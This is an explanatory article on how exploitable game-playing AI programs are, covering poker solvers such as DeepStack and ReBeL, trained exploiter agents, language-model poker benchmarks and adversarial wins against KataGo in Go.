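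Brown and colleagues think Modicum is probably much less exploitable than Baby Tartanian8, but the flop hold'em result does not establish this. Modicum also used unsafe solving in the first two rounds, so it had no guarantee there even if its values were accurate. Schmid points out that Modicum's method of evaluating positions has very limited guarantees and must be hand-crafted for each game.

### Making values depend on the ranges

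The other repair is to tell the value function how the players reached a position. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, suppose player 1 chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. If player 2 knows these probabilities and makes the best reply, player 1 averages

$$V(r,p,s)=\min(\,p-2s,\;\;2s-r,\;\;2r-2p\,)$$

The three terms are player 1's results against Rock, Paper and Scissors. "Always Rock" now has a value of −1 instead of 0, and the 50/30/20 mixture has a value of −0.1. The function reaches its maximum of 0 only at 40/40/20, so a search that uses it finds the equilibrium.

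Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why this works in general. They imagine a card game in which each player receives one of 52 cards but cannot look at it. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card. A referee who can see the player's card then draws an action using the probabilities announced for that card. Everyone hears the announcements and can work out how likely each player is to hold each card. This game is strategically the same as the original, in which players see their own cards, but it has no private information. Each position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and has a single well-defined value.

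In hold'em, each range contains 1,326 probabilities. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) trained neural networks to estimate the value of every private hand for each player from both ranges, the shared cards and the pot size. DeepStack solves its lookahead with a form of CFR. The players' strategies change in every iteration, which changes their ranges at the depth limit, so the program must query the network again at every position there. Modicum's values don't depend on the ranges, so it needs to evaluate each position only once.

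DeepStack computes a new strategy before each of its actions and discards it after acting. Between actions it keeps only its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much that hand may win. It uses these limits as the alternative payoffs in its next gadget game. When the opponent bets, DeepStack leaves the limits unchanged, because no action can be worth more to the opponent than the best one available. It therefore doesn't need to translate an unexpected bet and can start the next search from the actual pot.

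### What DeepStack's bound says

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if every value the search receives has an error below $\epsilon$, and the solver runs $T$ iterations of CFR each time, then the strategy's exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations reduce only the second term. However long the program searches, the limit stays above $k_1\epsilon$.

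Schmid found this pattern in Leduc hold'em and in Glasses, a small pursuit game on a graph. He searched one step ahead and obtained the values at the depth limit by running CFR there for 10, 20 or 40 iterations. Exploitability fell with more search iterations until it levelled off, and it levelled off lower when the values were more accurate.

The constants hide how quickly errors can accumulate. A more detailed version of the theorem limits exploitability after $d$ re-solving steps to

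$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon_E$$

Here $\epsilon_E$ is the network's error added up over all the hands the opponent might hold. The constant $k$ has the same form as in the bound for CFR but counts only the information sets in the lookahead. The constant $j$ is the number of subgames below the depth limit. In the first betting round, each betting sequence that ends the round leads to 22,100 subgames, one for each possible set of three shared cards.

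The value error counts twice at each re-solving step because it affects both the limits that DeepStack carries forward and the new search. A program that solves the start of the game and re-solves three times has an exploitability of at most $4k/\sqrt T+7j\epsilon_E$. The theorem shows that better values and longer searches lead towards equilibrium, but its constants are too large to show that a particular program is hard to exploit.

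DeepStack also departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. For example, it considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, so that it can act within a few seconds. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. In tests on the last betting round, leaving out bet sizes did little harm if a pot-sized bet remained. The total error in the values was 18 mbb/g with nine bet sizes, 26 with only pot-sized and all-in bets, and 65 with only twice-pot and all-in bets.

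The theorem also requires the limits on the opponent's hands to be best-response values, but DeepStack uses values from the solver's self-play. The self-play values produced less exploitable strategies in small games, but nobody had proved them sound. When DeepStack acts first in a betting round, it assumes in 90% of the solver's deals that the opponent's hand comes from an estimated range and that the opponent enters the subgame. This speeds up the search, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong.

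### When the search reaches unfamiliar ranges

Even without these shortcuts, the bound would require the network to be accurate for every pair of ranges that the search passes to it. A network learns from a sample of ranges, and researchers usually report its average error on similar samples. DeepStack's network for the second betting round had an average loss (the measure of error that training minimises) of 0.008 of the pot on its training examples and 0.034 on new examples from the same random generator. Part of this may be because a poker situation can have several equilibria with different values. Neither average shows the error for the worst range.

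Training samples can cover only a tiny part of the possible situations. To simplify the task, DeepStack sorts hands into 1,000 groups before passing a range to the network. Even if each group could only be in a range or out of it, each player would have about $10^{301}$ possible ranges. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million situations and another on 1 million.

An opponent can influence the network's inputs only indirectly, through public actions that determine where the next search starts. Suppose an opponent makes a series of bets that DeepStack's own solutions almost never include. The next search then starts from a DeepStack range made up mostly of the hands with which it would continue against those bets, which may be an unusual mix. The solver also tries various ranges for the opponent over many iterations, and the network must evaluate all of them. If the training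 data contained few similar ranges, the network's values may be wrong, and the solver will find a good strategy for the wrong payoffs.

Moravčík and colleagues tried to cover any range that CFR might produce on the way to a solution, not just those that occur in good play. Their generator sorts the possible hands by strength, splits them into a weaker half and a stronger half, and divides the total probability between the halves at random. It then splits each half in the same way until every hand has its own probability. Some of the resulting ranges are mostly strong hands, some are mostly weak hands, and others are more mixed. The generator also draws pot sizes from nearly the full span that the rules allow, so an unusually large pot alone does not take the network outside its training data.

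For ReBeL, the program in their 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues argue that random situations are an inefficient way to learn, like learning Go from randomly placed stones. ReBeL trains its value network on situations from its own play, in three steps:

1. The program solves a depth-limited subgame and adds the resulting values to the training data.
2. It picks a random iteration of the solver and follows that iteration's strategies to a position at the depth limit. Along the way, one of the players takes a random action 25% of the time.
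3. It starts a new search from that position, with the ranges that the chosen iteration implies, and repeats the process until the game ends.

With random iterations, the network also trains on ranges from unfinished solutions, which it will have to evaluate during later searches. In a test on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, a network trained this way did well, while one trained on uniformly random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack avoided that failure by grouping hands and generating more realistic ranges.

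ReBeL also chooses a random iteration when it plays a real opponent. To see why, suppose it is player 2 in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ and its solver finds that player 1 plays 40.01% Rock, 39.99% Paper and 20% Scissors. Unsafe search would always reply with Paper, which loses 2 points per game to Scissors. ReBeL instead assumes the strategies from a randomly chosen iteration. It may still play Paper every time after one search and Rock every time after another, but its choices average out to an approximate equilibrium as long as the opponent doesn't know which iteration it picked.

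This method keeps the ranges in real play close to those in training. Brown and colleagues warn that earlier safe methods could lead a program to ranges that never came up in self-play, where its networks may be inaccurate. They prove that ReBeL approximates an equilibrium if the value network's error is small at every position it might evaluate. Their proof that training achieves this assumes an idealised value function that stores the latest value for each situation it has seen. A real neural network generalises from similar situations, and its values for some of them can be wrong.

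An opponent can still choose actions that self-play rarely produces. With nine legal actions, ReBeL's random exploration selects a particular action for a particular player about once in 72 decisions (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/9). If the solver's own strategies never chose that action, a hand with one such action in each of three betting rounds would occur in training only about once in 370,000 hands. An opponent who found that this sequence caused errors in the network's output could use it whenever the cards allowed.

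Student of Games, which plays chess and Go as well as poker, also learns from self-play and search. Schmid and colleagues proved that it converges to perfect play as computing power and the network's capacity to approximate values increase. This guarantee, like those for DeepStack and ReBeL, depends on how accurate the learned values are.

Modicum doesn't take ranges as input, so unfamiliar ranges are not a problem for it. A network that estimated Modicum's values needed only 34 numbers to describe a position, compared with more than 2,000 for a network that takes ranges. However, Modicum is vulnerable to an opponent whose later play differs from all the strategies in its set. It also needs a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, while a network that takes ranges can learn without one.

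### How exploitable are these programs?

Local best response (LBR), the search-based opponent that won thousands of mbb/g from the competition bots, won nothing from DeepStack. The table shows its results with 95% confidence intervals. In rounds the table does not mention, LBR always checked or called.

| Bets available to LBR | Rounds | LBR's winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call) | All | −428 ± 87 |
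| Pot or all-in | Last two | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets | Last two | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets | Second, then fold or call | −602 ± 214 |

Moravčík and colleagues designed the last test to target the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its networks. They also changed the bet sizes that DeepStack considered for its own next action, and LBR still lost by about 400 mbb/g or more. Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1 had each lost to LBR in all four tests, so DeepStack lacks the flaws that made those bots easy to exploit.

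These results don't put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. LBR also lost to the bot without card abstraction, even though a full best response using the same bets could beat that bot. LBR ignores future betting, so it doesn't plan a series of actions that would lead DeepStack to an unfamiliar range.

ReBeL did even better against LBR, which lost 881 mbb/g, with a standard deviation of 94, when it could use only pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds. ReBeL also beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g and the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 486 mbb/g over 44,852 hands. None of these opponents had trained specifically against the value network of the program they faced.

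An exact best-response calculation is a much better test because it covers every possible opponent, including one that deliberately leads the search to unfamiliar ranges. Brown and colleagues made this calculation for ReBeL in small versions of Liar's Dice, where players roll their dice in secret and take turns making higher bids on how many dice show a particular face, until someone challenges a bid. The table compares ReBeL, which searched two actions ahead, with CFR on the whole game. CFR and each of ReBeL's searches ran for 1,024 iterations.

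| Dice per player | Faces per die | Exploitability of CFR on the whole game | Exploitability of ReBeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's figures are upper limits, because Brown and colleagues had to estimate its strategy by averaging 1,024 runs. Stopping early and using a learned value function seems to have made the strategy about ten times as exploitable as one found by solving the whole game, though exploitability remained low. In games this small, self-play can visit a large share of the possible situations, so the result may not carry over to hold'em.

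The largest game used to measure ReBeL's exploitability was a form of no-limit hold'em where both players check or call through the first two rounds. It has about $2\times10^{11}$ information sets, even with fixed stacks and bet sizes. ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game, while top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. ReBeL trained on many shared cards, stacks and bet sizes, but this measurement used only one set of four shared cards, one stack size and the standard bets. It covered every opponent strategy in that situation but did not show whether the network was equally accurate in others.

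Schmid describes training such value functions as an open problem. Researchers want to train a network that makes the whole search hard to exploit, but exploitability depends on how the search and the network interact. Reducing the network's average error is easier, but an opponent may be able to exploit a few large errors that hardly affect the average.

### Searching with a learned model of the game

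DeepStack and ReBeL need the exact rules of the game to search. They must also track every private hand or hidden position consistent with the public events, which is impossible in some games. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, an algorithm that avoids both requirements. LAMIR learns a model of the game from complete records of play and groups similar information sets, so the search considers only a fixed number of groups for each player at each public state.

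LAMIR lets both players choose among several strategies at the depth limit, as Modicum does for the opponent. It derives these strategies from changes that occurred while it trained its main strategy. It then solves the lookahead with CFR+ and uses a gadget game to connect each search with the previous one.

Kubíček and Lisý computed LAMIR's exact exploitability in two small bidding games, five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo. With enough groups of information sets, LAMIR was less exploitable than the strategy network it trained alongside its model using Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play method. Even when every information set in Goofspiel had its own group, LAMIR's exploitability did not reach 0, mainly because the learned model predicted some of the game's rewards incorrectly. Even without grouping, search with a learned model can therefore add to exploitability by solving a slightly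 different game.

In larger versions of Goofspiel, Kubíček and Lisý could only compare match results. LAMIR won 54% to 80% of its games against separately trained RNaD agents, depending on the number of cards and how it grouped information sets. In some of these games, more than $10^{18}$ hidden positions can be consistent with what both players know, so a search like DeepStack's would be infeasible.

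Grouping information sets also weakens CFR's guarantee, which requires perfect recall, because a player in the simplified game may forget something they knew earlier. Kubíček and Lisý note that CFR still converges for a special class of games with forgetting, which includes their simplified versions of Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo but not those of Battleship, Dark Chess and Stratego. LAMIR also isn't designed for games with chance events such as dealing cards, so it cannot yet replace DeepStack or ReBeL in poker.

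## What do trained exploiters find in hidden-information games?

Nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL are in full no-limit hold'em, but researchers can look for weaknesses by training an opponent to beat a specific agent. In smaller games, trained exploiters have won large amounts from agents that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and less from an agent trained to approach an equilibrium. The main published evaluations of the leading no-limit poker programs don't include this kind of test.

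### Learning against an opponent that doesn't change

When two agents learn by playing each other, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a strategy to make successful actions more likely, can then cycle through strategies instead of settling at an equilibrium. *NashDreamer* notes that the single-agent forms of these methods tend to do this in games with hidden information. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, both agents may drift from Rock to Paper, then to Scissors, then back to Rock.

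If one agent's strategy is fixed, the cycling stops. The exploiter can then treat that agent's choices as chance events, like the deal of the cards. For example, if the agent bets half the time with a Jack, that choice is equivalent to a coin toss. Only the exploiter still makes decisions, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can search for its best strategy, which is the best response to the fixed agent.

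A trained exploiter may not find the best response to an agent, so its winnings, like any other opponent's, are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If it wins nothing, this shows only that the agent's exploitability is at least 0, which is true of every strategy.

An exploiter can fail to beat an exploitable agent because game results are noisy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, always playing Rock wins 0.1 points per game on average from an agent that plays 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors. A single game's result has a standard deviation of about 1.04 points, so it takes about $(1.64\times1.04/0.1)^2\approx290$ games to be 95% confident that Rock wins on average. If Rock won only 0.01 points per game, it would take about 29,000 games. A poker exploiter has to detect such differences at many decisions, some of which rarely arise. The closer an agent is to equilibrium, the longer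 an exploiter must train before its failure is good evidence that the agent is hard to exploit.

### How approximate best response works

Timbers and colleagues call their exploiter approximate best response (ABR). It combines tree search with a neural network in the same way as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. ABR cannot see the agent's private cards, but it can look up how the agent would play each possible hand. To choose an action, it proceeds as follows:

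1. ABR works out the agent's range from the deal and the agent's actions so far.
2. It draws a hand from that range and simulates the rest of the game. The agent's strategy supplies the agent's replies, while the network suggests which of ABR's own actions to try.
3. When the simulation reaches a position that the search hasn't examined before, the network estimates the result. If the game ends first, ABR uses the actual result.
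4. ABR repeats this with newly drawn hands, using 800 simulations per decision in the hidden-information games. It then chooses an action according to how often the simulations chose each one.

After each game, ABR trains the network to predict the search's choices and the final result, so later searches start from better suggestions and estimates.

ABR keeps a single set of statistics for all the hands the agent might hold. If it searched separately for each hand, it would fold against stronger hands and bet against weaker ones. No legal strategy can do that, so the resulting estimate could be higher than the agent's true exploitability.

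Local best response (LBR), the search-based opponent that beat the competition bots, also tracks the agent's range, but it values hands by assuming that all betting will stop. ABR learns its values from play, so it can plan several bets ahead, and it works in games other than poker.

### How much of the true exploitability ABR finds

Timbers and colleagues tested ABR on agents whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The table gives the NashConv and the amount ABR found using a neural network. NashConv is the sum of what a best response wins in each seat. The units are chips in Leduc hold'em, points in Liar's Dice and big blinds in hold'em. A2C is a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains one part of a network to choose actions and another to estimate results.

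| Game | Agent | True NashConv | Found by ABR | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random play | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc hold'em | Random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc hold'em | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Hold'em | Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Hold'em | Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| Hold'em | Random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

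In Leduc, ABR's shortfall against random play came mainly from its network. When ABR stored a separate entry for every information set instead of using a network, it found 99.6% of the true value.

ABR did worst against the agent that always calls, even though that agent's strategy is very simple. LBR found 99% of the true value against the same agent because it assumes betting will stop, which is correct for an agent that never raises. Against random play in hold'em, LBR found 65% and ABR found 99%. Neither exploiter is better against every agent, so a careful test would use both and report the larger loss.

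The paper's text describes no-limit hold'em with four betting actions, but its table heading refers to limit hold'em. The always-call figure of 2.33 big blinds is twice the 1,163 mbb/g that Johanson and colleagues calculated for limit hold'em, which suggests that at least this number comes from the limit game.

All the agents in the table are highly exploitable, so the results don't show what share of the possible winnings ABR would find against an agent close to equilibrium, where those winnings are much smaller.

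ABR also takes a lot of computation. Computing an exact best response in Leduc takes 30 microseconds, while ABR takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. In large games, Timbers and colleagues ran ABR for a day on 68 Google machine-learning chips. They recommend it only where an exact calculation is impossible.

### Chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go and ran ABR against them. These games have no hidden information, but the results show how an exploiter can succeed or fail against a stronger agent. During its search, ABR predicted the agent's replies using only the agent's network, so it didn't have to run the agent's own search at every simulated move. It then played real games against the full agent.

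In chess, ABR learned to beat a version of the agent saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think ABR never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions were still far from perfect, since even the final one could beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher. ABR's failure therefore doesn't show that they were hard to exploit. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting ABR from a network that already predicts the results of the agent's own games, instead of a random one.

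ABR learned to beat a fairly strong Go agent, whose network won every game against the programs Pachi and GNU Go even without search. ABR succeeded no matter how many positions the agent searched per move, but more search made the exploit take significantly longer to find.

The exploit depends on how a game of Go is scored. When both players pass, human players agree on which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them before scoring. Most computer versions of Go skip this step and count every stone on the board. ABR kept playing until the board was almost full and then passed. The agent, whose network predicted a certain win, passed too and lost under the computer's scoring, though it would have won under human scoring. In one game, further search lowered the agent's estimate of passing from a certain win to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still passed because its search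 had run so many simulations of that move.

Timbers and colleagues think the agent had seen such positions only early in its training and had forgotten that passing there would lose. ABR steered the game to a position where the network's estimate was wrong. The same could happen to a poker program that relies on a value network. The opponents that beat KataGo, a much stronger Go program, were also trained to exploit it.

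### When a match hides most of the weakness

A match against a near-perfect opponent can greatly understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues played the Leduc A2C agent, which had trained for 100,000 games, against a strategy from 1,000 iterations of CFR+ that is exploitable for only about 0.00001 chips. The A2C agent lost 0.72 chips per game. Its NashConv is 4.78, so a best response would win 2.39 chips per game, averaged across the two seats, and the CFR+ strategy won only 30% of that.

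In Liar's Dice, the CFR+ strategy won 0.655 points per game out of a possible 0.79, more than four fifths. An agent's exploitability can't be calculated by multiplying its match loss by a fixed number, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to target its opponent's mistakes and wins only when the opponent makes a mistake against equilibrium play.

In both games, the A2C agent was slightly more exploitable than random play. Training had made it more predictable, and a best response could exploit its habits.

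### Agents trained by self-play

Other neural agents do much better in the worst case. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) describes ARMAC, which approximates CFR by training networks to estimate regrets from sampled games against saved versions of itself. Its best run in Leduc had a NashConv of 0.18, compared with 4.78 for the A2C agent.

They also trained ARMAC in a no-limit hold'em game that allowed only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. This game has about $4.4\times10^{13}$ information sets, so the researchers used LBR instead of an exact calculation. ARMAC won 519 ± 81 chips per hand from LBR when LBR could use all four actions, but lost 46 ± 26 chips per hand when LBR could only fold or call. The first test alone would have suggested that ARMAC had no weakness. An ideal exploiter could never do worse with more actions,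 so the difference must come from LBR's poor use of the extra ones.

Exact calculations avoid this problem, and they are now possible in games far larger than Leduc, which has 936 information sets. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, calculated exact exploitability in three such games:

- A hidden-move form of tic-tac-toe, with 23.3 million information sets.
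- A hidden-move form of the board game Hex on a 3×3 board, with 27.3 million.
- Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, with 52.4 million.

Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) is a form of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO uses what happened later in the game to estimate how much better an action was than the agent's average choice. In most single-player problems, these estimates become less noisy as the agent learns because its actions become more predictable, but in games with hidden information the noise stays because good strategies remain random.

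Fan and Farina illustrate this with matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 point if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 2 chooses Heads and Tails equally often, playing Heads is worth 0 to player 1 on average, but each game PPO samples gives +1 or −1. VRPO trains a second network to estimate the value of each possible action, then averages these estimates over player 2's choices, weighted by their probabilities. The result is close to 0 in every game if the network's estimates are accurate.

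In all three games, VRPO's exploitability, averaged over five runs, was more than 15% lower than that of four other policy-gradient methods with similar training. This comparison is relative, so an agent can do better than the other methods and still lose heavily to a best response.

Fan and Farina say that no general convergence theorem covers VRPO with neural networks. Some related methods have convergence proofs under idealised conditions. Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD) penalises the agent for moving away from a reference strategy and periodically updates that reference. According to *NashDreamer*, it converges to an equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the four methods VRPO beat, is only guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in which players sometimes choose worse actions, so its exploitability need not approach 0.

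For full no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina report only a match against the 2022 version of Slumbot, whose strategy was fixed before the match and which had not trained against VRPO. VRPO used no search during play and won by 33 ± 19 mbb/g over a million hands, but they don't consider this a decisive win.

### An exploiter against a Liar's Poker agent

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained exploiters against Solly, an agent for a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three private digits between 1 and 3 and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands. The other players either raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may make one new bid. The last bidder wins one unit from each other player if the bid was correct and pays each of them one unit if it was not.

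Solly learned by self-play with RNaD. The exploiters used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Unlike ABR, they learned only from playing, without looking up Solly's probabilities. The table shows Solly's results in the two-player game at \$1 per hand.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's hands won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
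|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | \$19 ± \$3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | \$9 ± \$3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −\$4 ± \$10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −\$12 ± \$3 |

The human players had decades of experience, and some had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s. Their 100 hands are too few to show whether they were better or worse than Solly. The exploiter's result is four standard errors from zero, so Solly clearly has a weakness. That weakness is worth at least about \$0.12 per hand, or 12% of the most a player can lose.

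In the three-player game, one exploiter played against two copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round, out of a maximum possible average of 2, against a version of Solly from early in training. Against later versions it won about 0.25, so Solly became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so size was probably not what limited it.

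Dewey and colleagues point out that the score is a lower bound, because a neural network only approximates the best response. The game has about $10^{17}$ states, and each exploiter trained for only a million steps. The exploiter also controlled just one of the three seats, and two opponents working together might win more. With three players, RNaD has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

### Language models at the poker table

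Large language models are another kind of untested poker player. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested several models over 5,000 hands each of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that computes its strategy during play. That program had beaten Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The models received each hand as text and had no calculators or other tools. To reduce the effect of luck, the benchmark uses AIVAT, a statistical correction that gives the same precision with about a tenth as many hands.

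Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether written advice from expert players would help. A program sorts the situation into categories, including 23 types of hand and about 60 betting patterns, and gives the model only the advice that applies. It also limits how much the model can bet or call with each type of hand, and the model chooses among the remaining actions. The table combines results from both papers, in mbb/g.

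| Player | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | −178 ± 37 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | Not tested |
| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | Not applicable | −132 ± 19 |
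| Always fold | −646 ± 33 | Not applicable |

The GPT-5 models used their highest reasoning setting. Li and colleagues take the result for Opus 4.6 without PokerSkill from the earlier benchmark but give its error as 44 instead of 86, so the improvement with PokerSkill is less certain for that model than their figures suggest. The always-fold player lost less than the usual 750 mbb/g, presumably because it won the blinds whenever GTO Wizard AI folded first.

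Each loss, like a loss to a trained exploiter, is a lower bound on exploitability, so GPT-5.3, for example, is exploitable for at least about 160 mbb/g. PokerSkill lowered this bound for the models that used it, but a lower bound can fall while exploitability stays the same or rises. With PokerSkill, all three models also lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. That indirect comparison doesn't show that they would beat Slumbot or that they are harder to exploit.

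### Mistakes that the benchmark cannot detect

Provost and colleagues divide poker mistakes into two kinds. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never choose and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would sometimes choose, but that the agent chooses too often or too rarely. The benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes.

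In equilibrium, a player mixes only actions that are equally good against the opponent's equilibrium strategy $\sigma_2^*$. An agent can therefore mix those same actions in any proportions and still get the game value $v$:

$$u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)=v$$

Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 100 after all the cards are out. In equilibrium, one third of these bets are bluffs. If the agent's hand beats only bluffs, calling is worth $\tfrac13\times200-\tfrac23\times100=0$ chips, the same as folding. An agent that always folds therefore scores the same as one that calls at the equilibrium frequency of one half.

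If the agent calls half the time, a bluff wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average of 0. If the agent always folds, every bluff wins 100 chips, so an opponent that adapts could bluff with every losing hand. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it would keep bluffing at the equilibrium rate. Even an infinite number of hands against an exact equilibrium strategy would not reveal that always folding is a mistake.

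Provost and colleagues found signs that language models make many frequency mistakes. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed this could fold to every reraise unless they held a strong hand. The models also randomised less than GTO Wizard AI and seemed to consider only the hand they held, rather than the whole range of hands they might hold. Provost and colleagues judge the models "likely highly exploitable", but didn't measure how exploitable they are.

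The models also misread their cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards shared a suit in about 2% of hands. Li and colleagues quote a hand in which Opus 4.6 held three fours but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen with no pair. These misreadings often lead to expected-value mistakes, which the benchmark can detect. PokerSkill prevents many of these misreadings by working out the type of hand for the model.

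PokerSkill may have other weaknesses. It gives similar advice for all hands of the same type, much as card abstraction gave similar hands the same strategy. Its code is public, so an opponent could study the rules before playing. This would not hurt an equilibrium strategy, but PokerSkill isn't guaranteed to play one.

Training an exploiter against a language model would be expensive. Li and colleagues paid about \$0.30 per hand to run GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill, so a million training hands would cost about \$300,000. ABR would cost even more because it needs the model's action probabilities for every hand the model might hold, not just the action it chose.

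### The strongest poker programs

Provost and colleagues, who developed GTO Wizard AI, state that it plays with close to zero exploitability. The win over Slumbot cannot confirm this. Slumbot's strategy comes from an abstraction, so a program could beat it by a wide margin and still have serious weaknesses.

The main evaluations of DeepStack, Libratus, Modicum, ReBeL, VRPO and GTO Wizard AI rely on matches, local best response (LBR) or exact calculations in smaller games. None reports testing the finished program in full no-limit hold'em against an opponent trained to exploit it. Someone may have published such a test elsewhere, but these programs' reputation for being hard to exploit isn't based on one.

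A trained exploiter could look for weaknesses that existing tests don't cover. ReBeL, for example, considers at most nine actions at a time, and when an opponent bets an unusual amount, it adds that bet to its search. Brown and colleagues calculated its exploitability in the reduced form of hold'em, but only for the standard bet sizes. An exploiter that could bet any amount would also test how well ReBeL handles unusual bets.

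One obstacle to training an exploiter is the target program's speed. If the program takes three seconds per action and replies once in each simulation, ABR's 800 simulations would take at least 40 minutes per decision. A DQN exploiter needs only one reply per step, so a million steps would take about 35 days on one machine, or less on several. But it would have to learn from the noisy results of individual hands.

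Programs that don't search during play are much easier to test. VRPO chooses its actions directly from a network, so an exploiter could play a very large number of hands against it with little computation. Public agents would help too. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) released four strong no-limit agents, a standard evaluation procedure and an online testing platform because researchers had no common benchmark.

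## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak adversaries?

Superhuman Go programs can lose to weak adversaries because their neural networks misjudge some positions that rarely arise in training, and searching ahead doesn't always correct the mistake. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo. Anyone can download KataGo, so Wang and colleagues could run a test missing from the main evaluations of the leading poker programs. They trained an opponent against the finished program, then had it play KataGo at full strength. The opponent plays Go at a beginner's level, but it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human.

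### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program improves on these outputs with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. To decide where to look next, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

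$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions examined so far after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, $N$ is the sum of $n(c)$ over all the moves, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the search has used all its visits, the program favours the move it has examined most.

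During training, the program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the winner.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network at the time played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman from about 128 visits. They estimate that with 512 visits it was about 650 Elo points stronger than the best human, so it should win about 98% of games against that player.

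### Why self-play comes without a bound

Go is easier than poker in one respect, because a program that knew the correct value of every position could play perfectly without randomising. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Self-play reaches a tiny fraction of them, and the network has to generalise to the rest. The bound for CFR covers every decision point, but no theorem limits the network's error in positions that self-play never reached, so nobody can say in advance how exploitable KataGo will be after a given amount of training.

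Idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, converge to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. KataGo instead plays against its current network, and its search finds an improved move rather than a true best response. Unlimited search would also remove every weakness, because the program could follow each line of play to the end of the game, but no real program can train or search without limit.

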